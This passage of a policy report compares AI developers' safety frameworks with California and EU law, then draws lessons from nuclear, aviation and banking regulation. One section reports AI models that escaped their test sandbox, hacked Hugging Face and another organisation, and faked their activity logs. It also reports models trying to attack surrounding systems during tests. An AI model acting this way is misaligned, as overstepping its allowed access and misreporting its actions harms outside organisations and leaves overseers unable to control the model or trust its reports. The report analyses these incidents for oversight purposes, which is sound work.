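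Before the law took effect, 113 of 144 material changes to existing commitments (78 percent) weakened, removed or relocated them. Afterwards, 117 of 162 (72 percent) did. OpenAI's April 2025 revision, which came before any of these laws applied, had one of the highest shares, at 30 of 32 (94 percent). The share varied considerably among the six revisions made after the law took effect.

| Revision | Material changes to existing commitments | Weakened, removed or relocated | New commitments |
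|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 60 | 56 (93%) | 26 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 57 |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 13 | 9 (69%) | 8 |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 15 | 11 (73%) | 9 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 34 | 24 (71%) | 10 |

These figures do not suggest that the law made weakening more common, but they cannot rule it out. There are only six revisions on each side, and Zhu draws no causal conclusion from them. Companies could also have changed their frameworks early because they knew laws were coming, which would make the period before January a poor baseline. The percentages leave out new commitments, and they count a change to a meeting schedule the same as the removal of a promise to pause. The coding also depends partly on judgement. Anthropic's Claude models did much of it, Zhu settled the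 disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently.

Individual changes can be more informative when a company explains them. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months about how to improve its framework. In 2026, it changed this to at least every 12 months, citing "align[ing] with regulatory obligations". The EU's Code and California's law both require a review at least once a year, so Microsoft lowered its own standard to the legal minimum. However, the change concerned a fairly minor procedure, and neither set of rules prevented Microsoft from keeping the shorter interval.

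xAI's change was more substantial, but its cause is harder to establish. In 2025, the company promised to deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Gallagher reports that a week after publishing this limit, xAI released a coding model with a score of 71.9 percent and argued that the limit did not apply to a model of that kind. In June 2026, the company replaced the number with a general promise to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria", including a safety margin. The new wording closely resembles the EU's Code, which lets each provider choose its own criteria. European rules may therefore have supplied the vaguer language, but the number had already become awkward for xAI before California's law took effect.

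Some developers made their wording vaguer before California's law took effect. Google DeepMind revised its threshold for automated research in September 2025, removing the example of a twofold acceleration and the reference to progress between 2020 and 2024. The new wording mentions only substantial acceleration "from historical rates", so an outsider would find it harder to show that a model had crossed the threshold, whether or not the promise was legally binding.

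Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argues that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards, so a flexible law that leaves the details to technologists may be better than a prescriptive one. Gallagher partly agrees, but wants independent experts rather than the companies to write those details. The revisions support Gallagher's concern that companies may choose weak wording, but they don't show that a legislature would have chosen better wording or that fixed rules would have stayed useful for long.

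### What European oversight has required

The EU's Code limits this freedom more than California's law does, because its signatories must assess four named risks and justify their criteria to the AI Office. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the AI Act and demonstrate their compliance in some other way.

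Developers' public documents have changed since then in ways that fit the Code. Anthropic's compliance framework covers all four named risks, and xAI has adopted the language of systemic risk. OpenAI published a companion document, the Frontier Governance Framework, about 13 months after the second version of its Preparedness Framework. But the largest group of new commitments in Zhu's comparison came from Meta, the company that had refused to sign. It added 57 in 2026, about a third of the total across all 12 revisions. Meta's additions make it hard to credit every improvement to signing the Code, but they do not show that the Code had no effect on other developers, because the Act and California's law may have influenced Meta even though it did not sign.

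Outsiders can see only some of the effects of European oversight. AI Office officials may privately get developers to make changes that never appear in a public document, so the public record could understate the Code's influence.

The Commission's first known questions to individual companies about this kind of risk followed incidents rather than a review of the companies' thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October 2026, the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. These steps show that officials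 are willing to question developers' judgement, but an investigation is weaker evidence than a finding, and a plan to open one is weaker still.

### Effects on disclosure, enforcement, amendment and safeguards

The evidence is strongest for disclosure. In its compliance framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, Anthropic told the public about risks that its voluntary policy leaves out. The law's wider effect is harder to measure because some of the same information would have appeared without it. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed.

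Setting the scope from outside clearly changes the legal powers of enforcement, but evidence of the effect is limited. In 2025, critics could accuse Google of breaking a promise over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they could not point to a state law that made its framework binding. A year later, the Midas Project could point to such a law in its case against OpenAI, and OpenAI had to defend its legal compliance as well as its reputation. The dispute does not show that an official would accept the Midas Project's reading, or that a penalty would change how OpenAI deploys its next model.

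Limits on amendment appear weak so far. Zhu calls a material change "silent" if the developer's own account does not identify both the change and its direction. By that strict standard, 60 percent of changes were silent in three revisions before 2026 for which the developer gave an account, and 67 percent were silent in five afterwards. Across all eight revisions, 70 percent of the changes that weakened commitments were silent, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened them. The numbers are too small to show that the law had no effect, but there is no sign in them that it made revisions clearer.

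This may be partly because a company can explain why it revised a framework without listing everything that changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. Anthropic partly does this in its compliance framework, whose changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But the company has removed the first three versions from the website where it publishes the framework, so readers cannot check the changelog against them. It still publishes old versions of its voluntary policy, so the public can examine that policy's history more easily than the legal document's.

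xAI published no account at all of its June 2026 revision, in which Zhu counted 44 material changes, including new commitments. That does not by itself establish a breach of California's law. The duty to give reasons applies to a "material modification" of a framework, which the statute does not define, and Zhu's test concerns individual commitments. It also applies only to developers above the revenue limit. The case does show how much a developer can revise without giving the public an explanation.

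The evidence is weakest for substantive safeguards. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported testing Mythos 5 for risks covered by both of its documents, so the legal framework is part of the company's testing. But Anthropic had studied cyberattacks before the law applied, and it might have run the same tests anyway. OpenAI said in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that it was speeding up work on internal monitoring, but attributed this to the growing abilities of its models. Neither example isolates the effect of a law. Better evidence would be a company adding a safeguard or delaying a release because a regulator had rejected its judgement that the risk was acceptable.

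## Which rules covered the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

OpenAI held back work in the summer of 2026 after an incident, not a regulator's ruling. In July, the company disclosed that models under internal evaluation had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, apparently without instructions to do either. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released or publicly named.

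OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act were all in force at the time. Each covers dangerous cyber capabilities in some form, but probably none clearly applied to the incident.

### OpenAI's own threshold

OpenAI's framework requires a halt to further development when a model reaches the Critical level. Within days of the disclosure, several experts told Fortune that the models appeared to have reached that level. Nathan Calvin of Encode asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not meet the threshold, the company had to explain how the threshold worked. When Fortune asked OpenAI, a spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish its findings, but did not say what level the models had reached.

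Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the framework covered the incident, but the wording is open to dispute. One route to the Critical level requires exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems. Johnston acknowledged that the flaws involved might not have been severe enough, and a single incident is little evidence about many systems. The other route, a new attack strategy against a hardened target, has neither requirement, but OpenAI could still dispute that Hugging Face was a hardened target or that the strategy was new.

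In its August statement about Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the incident, OpenAI said Sol's level was High, not Critical. When it later confirmed that Astra was Critical, it called Astra the first model to which it was giving that rating, which implies that it had not rated the unnamed model Critical. But OpenAI did not give the unnamed model's results in either statement or explain why the incident was not enough to settle that model's rating.

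OpenAI has since deactivated the unnamed model, according to Fortune (2026). That removes the immediate danger. But if the model had reached the Critical level before the test, OpenAI should have had the framework's safeguards for development in place when the test began.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet through their tools. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. From 7 August, it paused any work with Astra that did not meet the company's new security requirements, and it held back one large training run until 28 August.

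It is less clear whether this was the halt that the framework promises. In August, OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical but had not yet decided, and it let work continue where the new requirements were met. By the time it confirmed the level on 1 September, it had already restarted the large training run and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. The duty to halt therefore never clearly took effect. OpenAI may have achieved much of what a halt would have, at what it called "great cost", but it decided itself what to stop and when to restart.

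Even a perfectly clear Critical threshold might have missed the problem, because it measures what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI's framework sets no High or Critical threshold for a tendency to break out. After the incident, OpenAI tested whether a model facing very hard security tasks would try to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI found that Sol, without the safeguards used for the public version, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, while Astra, the more capable and higher-rated model, never did. OpenAI ran the comparison itself in a simulated setting, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

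The framework also ties most of its duties to deployment. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it used for released models would have prevented the incident, but it had switched them off to measure the models' full abilities. Evaluators often need to do this, but it can make a model more dangerous during a test than after its release, when more of the company's commitments apply.

### The four kinds of incident in state law

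California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force in July. The New York and Illinois laws define a reportable incident in the same way, so the answer in California will probably hold there too once those laws apply. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) compared the incident with each of SB 53's four categories of reportable incident.

Three of the categories do not apply because they require actual harm. The incident injured nobody, which rules out the categories for access to model weights and for loss of control, although loss of control most closely describes what happened. The known losses were also far too small for the category of harm from a catastrophic risk.

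The fourth category, deception of the developer, does not require harm, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a material increase in catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, since they had bypassed its restrictions to cheat on a test. But the models might simply have used every available means to complete the task, and the public did not yet know whether they had hidden what they were doing. An investigation published in late August by the nonprofit research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the models had faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. This makes it considerably easier to argue that the models deceived OpenAI.

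California's law excludes a test only if it was designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI was measuring hacking skill and, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, had not planned for an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the exclusion as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading is closer to the text.

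The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Even if OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which California's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes, the incident would also have to show that an attack with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage had become materially more likely. Arnold and Llerena doubt that a break-in with limited losses shows this, because most improvements in a model's abilities increase the harm it could do.

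California officials also concluded that the law did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report for every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

Snow spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the logs. Those findings might not have changed the office's view, since the condition about catastrophic risk would remain. But the timing supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism of the law, that officials may need the facts in a report before they can tell whether the company had to file one.

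SB 53 also requires OpenAI to follow its published framework, whether or not an incident is reportable. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the incident. If he brought a case against OpenAI for not following its framework, he might have to persuade a court that the unnamed model was Critical. OpenAI's loose wording would then make this harder for the state to prove, as it does for outside critics. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

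### The EU exemption for research and testing

European law can apply before anyone is hurt. It requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, lists loss of control as one of them. But Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research, which has studied how the Act treats in-house models, interprets this as exempting work done before any deployment, internal or external.

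The European Commission nevertheless sent information requests about safety, security and training to more than 30 AI companies in August, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face incident and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

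Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the inquiry, which led to a dispute over the exemption. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it was "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped from a test.

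Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that an unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said that it could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission reportedly compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

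Scannell has the stronger argument on the wording, because placing a model on the market and putting it into service both sound like things a company chooses to do. The Commission has a good argument based on the purpose of the research exemption. Lawmakers presumably exempted research because it normally stays inside the laboratory, and in this case it did not.

But under the official's reading, the Act would apply only after containment had failed. Officials could punish a company for an escape but could not have required a stronger test environment beforehand. The threat of a fine might still encourage precautions, although a company that thinks an escape very unlikely may not take the threat seriously.

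Another possible reply is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg this in early December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). This reading would let the Commission examine what OpenAI did before the test, but the Commission would have to explain why the exemption did not protect that research.

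The answer may differ between the two models. Fortune described Sol as newly released on 25 July, while Euronews reported that the incidents took place before the models reached the EU market. If Sol was on sale in the EU during any of the relevant testing, the exemption would be harder to invoke for Sol than for the unnamed model, which OpenAI never released.

No formal proceedings had opened by 6 December. Bloomberg reported that the decision could be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

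### Unsettled discretion and a definition that missed

OpenAI's framework was broad enough to cover the incident, but applying it was up to the company, which did not publicly settle whether the unnamed model was Critical. Under California's legal definition, which OpenAI could not rewrite, it was fairly clear that nobody had to tell the state that AI models had broken into another company. Because the wording is fixed, a developer cannot explain its duty away, but officials also cannot extend that duty to an event that legislators did not describe.

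Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, would probably have wanted the law to cover the incident. He told KQED in July that the law was strong but that the work was not finished. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. KQED reports that Newsom signed SB 53 only after legislators had softened it to overcome industry objections, so some of its narrowness was probably a concession needed to pass it rather than a drafting mistake.

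More general laws may apply where the specialised ones do not. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, though OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. Such a law does not depend on a capability threshold or on how much computation was used to train a model. But laws against hacking usually depend on what a person knew or intended, so they fit poorly when a company's models do something the company did not ask for.

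OpenAI also limited the scope of the outside investigation. METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. They still found important facts, including the faked logs, but they could not establish whether OpenAI should have acted sooner, which is much of what a regulator would want to know.

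### Proposals to close the gaps

Wiener thinks California should have adopted SB 1047, which would have required leading developers to undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut a model down. Calvin argues that by now the state could have had mandatory audits and a requirement that companies prevent losses of control. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was "designed to be updated" as threats change.

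Nobody can test what SB 1047 would have achieved, because it was vetoed. A yearly audit might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment, or it might have taken place months before the models involved existed. The claim that the bill would have covered the incident is also more modest than the claim that it would have prevented it.

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report events likely to change what the government or the public understands about risk, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security. Loss of control and theft of weights would count even if nobody was hurt. Deception would be enough to require a report, but it would no longer be a condition of the one category that doesn't require harm.

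This would clearly have included the Hugging Face incident, but it could also produce many reports. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, METR used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents of AI agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Some were much less serious than a break-in at another company, and a state office with few specialists could struggle to sort them. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping the basic duty light. A developer could send a short notice first and a fuller account later, or combine less urgent incidents in a periodic report. The law could require more demanding disclosures only for incidents in its narrow categories.

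They also want agencies to have the power to refine the triggers by regulation and investigate serious events. At present, a report needs little more than a date and a short summary. It would not have to include how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether there had been earlier warnings or when the company told Hugging Face. METR has separately called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Investigators with legal powers would not have to accept a developer's limits on dates and subjects.

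OpenAI asked California on 21 August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed a year earlier. It wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, and to require stronger security throughout development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to seek changes to the law.

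Some observers suspect a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said compliance costs could create a "moat" protecting established companies from newer ones, though he accepts that the protections may be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI made a similar argument against state rules in 2025, when it warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

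OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses extra computation equal to about 20 percent of the computation it monitors, so a developer running $10 million worth of monitored work would pay about $2 million more. Because this cost rises in proportion to the work monitored, it would not by itself favour large companies. Security teams, legal advice and review committees would weigh more heavily on small developers, since even they need some of each. But SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so start-ups would be largely unaffected unless legislators also lowered that limit.

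A more immediate concern is that OpenAI's proposal defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could both get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That fits the Hugging Face break-in well, but it would probably not cover another incident OpenAI disclosed the same week, in which an unreleased model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That model also escaped OpenAI's controls, but posting on a public site does not necessarily expose anyone's confidential information.

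## How have other industries divided the power to say what is safety-relevant?

OpenAI's proposal to California raises an old problem in regulation, which is how to specify in law the events and changes that a company must bring to the authorities. American nuclear and aviation regulators, and bank supervisors around the world, have let companies make many of these judgements, but under rules that the companies did not write. The rules failed badly in one aviation case and worked less well than intended in banking.

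### Changes at a nuclear plant

The operator of a nuclear power plant regularly replaces parts, revises procedures and runs tests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not review every change in advance. Instead, its rule 10 CFR 50.59 tells operators which ones need approval. Operators compare each change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents that might happen there and the calculations showing that it could cope with them. Under the rule, which appears in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, an operator must obtain a licence amendment before making a change that would:

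- make an accident in the analysis more than minimally more frequent, or its consequences more than minimally worse;
- do the same for a malfunction of equipment that is important to safety;
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
- depart from the method of evaluation used in the safety analysis.

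The last criterion applies to calculations as well as equipment. Suppose an operator moves its accident calculations to a newer computer and the results change by less than 1 percent, which is within their margin of error. The operator needs no approval because the results are essentially the same. It does need approval before switching to a method that the NRC has not approved for that purpose, even if it thinks the new method is better. AI developers need no such approval. Anthropic, for example, changed the baseline for measuring AI progress while it was approaching its own threshold for automated research.

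Guidance gives "minimal" a more definite meaning than "material" has in AI frameworks. An increase in the calculated radiation dose from an accident is minimal if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit, and if the new dose stays within any stricter guideline for that accident. If the calculated dose is 5 units and the limit is 25, the gap is 20, so the operator may raise the dose by 2, to 7. The next change starts from 7 and may add only 1.8, a tenth of the remaining 18. Small increases can still add up, but the largest permitted increase shrinks after each one.

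The operator applies the criteria first. It must keep a written record of why a change did not need approval and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. Under a similar rule, the hurried research director in the invented AI company could still decide that an improved model needed no new tests, but would have to give reasons to a regulator that might disagree.

Industry has some influence over how operators read the rule. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, wrote a guide to applying it, which the NRC uses in its own guidance. But only the NRC can amend the criteria, and it has relaxed them. Operators once needed approval for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC (1999) considered a staff proposal to drop that test and allow minimal increases in risk, and adopted the new criteria later that year.

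Politicians can also press for changes to the criteria. In 2026, the NRC responded to an executive order by proposing to replace qualitative safety tests with thresholds based on data and focused on "credible, realistic risks", according to Power Magazine. Unlike an AI developer, a plant operator cannot rewrite the criteria just before an awkward decision, but a government can loosen them for the whole industry at once.

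### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety standards for American aircraft, but it authorises some manufacturers' employees to check designs against them on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

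In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly forced the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

Boeing had to classify how serious an unintended activation of MCAS would be. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the company had chosen "major" for normal flight, two levels below "catastrophic". Under the usual guidance, a major failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. The FAA wrote the categories and their requirements, but Boeing had a large say in whether the strictest requirements applied to MCAS.

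The classification depended on what pilots would do. Boeing's hazard assessment assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that a pilot would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that the crews in the two accidents had not behaved as Boeing assumed.

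Boeing also changed MCAS during certification. It had designed the software for certain high-speed turns, then adapted it for low speeds, which made it much more aggressive. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the safety assessments had not been consistently updated to reflect these changes. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board responsible for pilot training was not fully aware of how MCAS worked and could not properly judge what training pilots needed.

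The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing did not share the result of a simulator test in which its own test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS. The pilot called the condition "catastrophic". The committee's investigators also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the investigators' five main themes, referring to the position of Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA.

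Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the international experts, who had no stake in that dispute, also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's work on it. They reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, and thought a shortage of FAA specialists might have contributed.

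Most aviation authorities delegate some of this work, and only one passenger had died on a US airline in more than ten years. The experts thought that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. But the FAA depended on Boeing to tell it that MCAS had become important enough to need attention.

A second weakness concerned what counted as a change. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX as a new version of it. Under the FAA's rule for changed products, Boeing had to reassess only the parts it had altered and the areas those alterations affected. The experts found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, but that it did not adequately cover the combined effect of many changes. They recommended that the FAA assess every change in the context of the whole aircraft and learn of all design assumptions early. They also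 wanted Boeing employees who acted for the FAA to be able to speak to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it works and how it can fail. The FAA must also approve each of the manufacturers' employees who will act on its behalf, and it must check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating findings on critical systems. Congress kept delegation but took away much of Boeing's discretion over what to disclose.

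### Banks' estimates of their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with their shareholders' money, known as capital, so that they can absorb losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for how much capital they need. In the standard approach, most loans to companies count in full toward this requirement, however safe the borrower. From 2007, the Basel II standard allowed banks to use their own models instead. A bank estimated each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and the lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed.

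Outsiders had much more control over this system than they have over AI frameworks. Banks still produced the estimates, but the Basel Committee wrote the formula that turned them into capital requirements. In Germany, supervisors had to approve each model, the bank had to have used it internally for at least three years, and the bank could not later change it without permission.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared those estimates with what happened, using the German central bank's records of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 had adopted the new approach. These banks moved their loans to it in stages as supervisors approved their models, so for several years each bank reported estimates both for loans whose capital requirement depended on them and for loans whose requirement did not.

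| Loans at the 45 banks | Capital depended on the bank's estimate | Capital did not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks underestimated defaults only where a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold. Differences between borrowers might have explained this, so the researchers also compared estimates for companies that had borrowed from several banks. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower where they determined how much capital the bank had to hold.

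The gap was also larger where banks had more to gain from it. Banks with little capital to spare gave lower estimates for the same companies. A small reduction in the estimate saved the most capital on the quarter of loans that the banks rated safest. The average estimated default rate for these loans was 0.06 percent, but 0.53 percent defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates for all the loans under the new approach would have raised the capital required for their unsecured part by about €34.7 billion, or 76 percent. The quarter rated safest accounted for €24.4 billion of that increase.

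None of this proves fraud, and the researchers do not allege it. Banks could produce low estimates without intending to mislead, because a bank whose model happens to be too optimistic about a company may be the one that wins its business. But banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that this is not the full explanation. However, the researchers could calculate interest rates for only a small part of the sample. The study also covers only one country in the years around a financial crisis, and it does not weigh the lost safety against the benefits of extra lending.

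Supervisors had approved these models and still missed the problem. They reviewed each model separately, so each review had less data than the researchers did, and they could not see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues (*Journal of Finance*, 2022) concluded that sophisticated rules can backfire when strategic behaviour is hard to detect. They doubted that supervisors could solve the problem by writing the models themselves, because banks would adapt to those too.

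The Basel Committee responded mainly by limiting how much a bank could gain from using its own estimates. Under its 2017 reforms, a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets, the total its capital requirement is based on, both with its own models and under the standard approach. It must use the model-based total unless that is lower than 72.5 percent of the standard total, a minimum called the "output floor", in which case it must use the floor.

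The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Risk-based capital requirements* gives an example, here in billions of euros. A bank's models produce total risk-weighted assets of 76, and the standard approach produces 140. The floor is 72.5 percent of the standard figure, or 101.5, so the bank must use 101.5 instead of 76. With a basic capital requirement of 8 percent, it needs about €8.1 billion in capital rather than €6.1 billion. Adjusting its models to lower their total from 76 to 60 would not reduce that requirement. A bank whose models produced 120 would be above the floor and could keep using them.

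The capital floor does not require supervisors to prove that a bank's model is wrong. The *Basel III Capital Floor Technical Note* from OSFI, Canada's banking regulator, describes the floor as a protection against "aggressive modeling behavior". But the floor also makes some banks with accurate models and safe loans hold more capital than they need.

The figure was partly the result of bargaining. Disagreement over the floor delayed the reforms by a year, according to Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*, and the result was near the middle of the 70 to 75 percent range that markets expected. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Transitional arrangements* phases the floor in from 50 percent in 2023 to 72.5 percent in 2028. Canada started at 65 percent, but in July 2024 its regulator, OSFI, postponed the next increase by a year to see what other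 countries would do. In February 2025, it put off further increases indefinitely. Regulators, like AI developers, can therefore hesitate because they fear losing ground to less careful competitors.

### What carries over to AI

Researchers who study AI safety frameworks disagree more about how much will transfer from other industries than about whether to learn from them. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared five developers' frameworks with international risk management standards, including one for medical devices. They want developers to justify their thresholds and link them to the likelihood and severity of harm, as the older standards would require. But they found that the standards are often abstract, were not designed for frontier AI and change slowly. The International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards only every five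 years. Bommasani and colleagues also draw on the history of several industries, but note that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation.

That lack makes the banking comparison less reassuring. Behn and colleagues could detect biased estimates because they had nearly 238,000 yearly observations of loans under the model-based approach, and a default is easy to recognise. Suppose an AI developer put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.06 percent when it was really 0.53 percent, the same error that banks made about their safest loans. On average, almost 190 years would pass before the first catastrophe (1 ÷ 0.0053), so nobody could discover the error by waiting. Developers also make some predictions that outsiders could check within months, such as how well the next model will do on a particular test. Outsiders could use a record of those predictions to see whether a company tends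 to be too optimistic, but not whether it is right about catastrophes.

If banks skewed their estimates in their own favor under supervisors who could approve or reject their models, AI developers probably face at least as strong a temptation when they judge their own thresholds. An output floor for AI would be a fixed minimum that applied regardless of the developer's own assessment. The shared cyberattack threshold that Anterola and colleagues proposed is one example, because any model with a measurable success rate on the 32-step attack would need stronger safeguards. However, bank supervisors already had a standard calculation that worked for every bank. No similar calculation exists for AI and biological weapons, where Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to quantify how much models help.

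Parts of the nuclear rule would be easier to copy. A developer could record its reasons whenever it decides that an improved model needs no new tests, and send a summary to a regulator. It could also need approval to change how it measures a dangerous capability. The rest of the rule depends on a detailed analysis of one plant with a limited set of functions, whereas people can use a general-purpose model for so many things that almost any improvement might make a new type of accident possible. The developer would then have to seek approval for nearly every update, or would learn to interpret that criterion so narrowly that it meant little. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, the NRC accepts that the criteria may not readily apply even to nuclear plants whose licences rest more heavily on probability estimates.

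The 737 MAX may be the closest comparison, because the main difficulty was recognising that a change mattered. AI developers also improve their models in stages, and the California law leaves them to decide when a model is "substantially modified". A regulator that reviewed only the changes a developer called substantial could miss the combined effect of many small ones. It could also confirm that the developer had followed every rule and still misjudge whether the model was safe. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with FAA regulations, and the House investigators took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate.

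Aviation regulators also had advantages that AI regulators lack. The FAA had its own engineers and decades of accident investigations to learn from, and a major certification programme typically takes about five years. Even so, the FAA did not have enough specialists to follow the changes to MCAS. The EU's AI Office has to keep up with models that can change substantially within months, and in 2025 the Code of Practice's drafters thought it badly needed more staff.

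## Which outside body could set the scope, and who would control it?

The FAA had full legal authority over Boeing but relied on the company to tell it that MCAS had changed. A body that set the scope of AI commitments would need expertise as well as authority, and someone would need the power to correct its mistakes. In the second half of 2026, American politicians and companies proposed giving parts of this job to a federal regulator, an industry standards body and independent auditors. Another option is public deliberation, in which a cross-section of citizens weighs the choices.

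### Three bills in Congress

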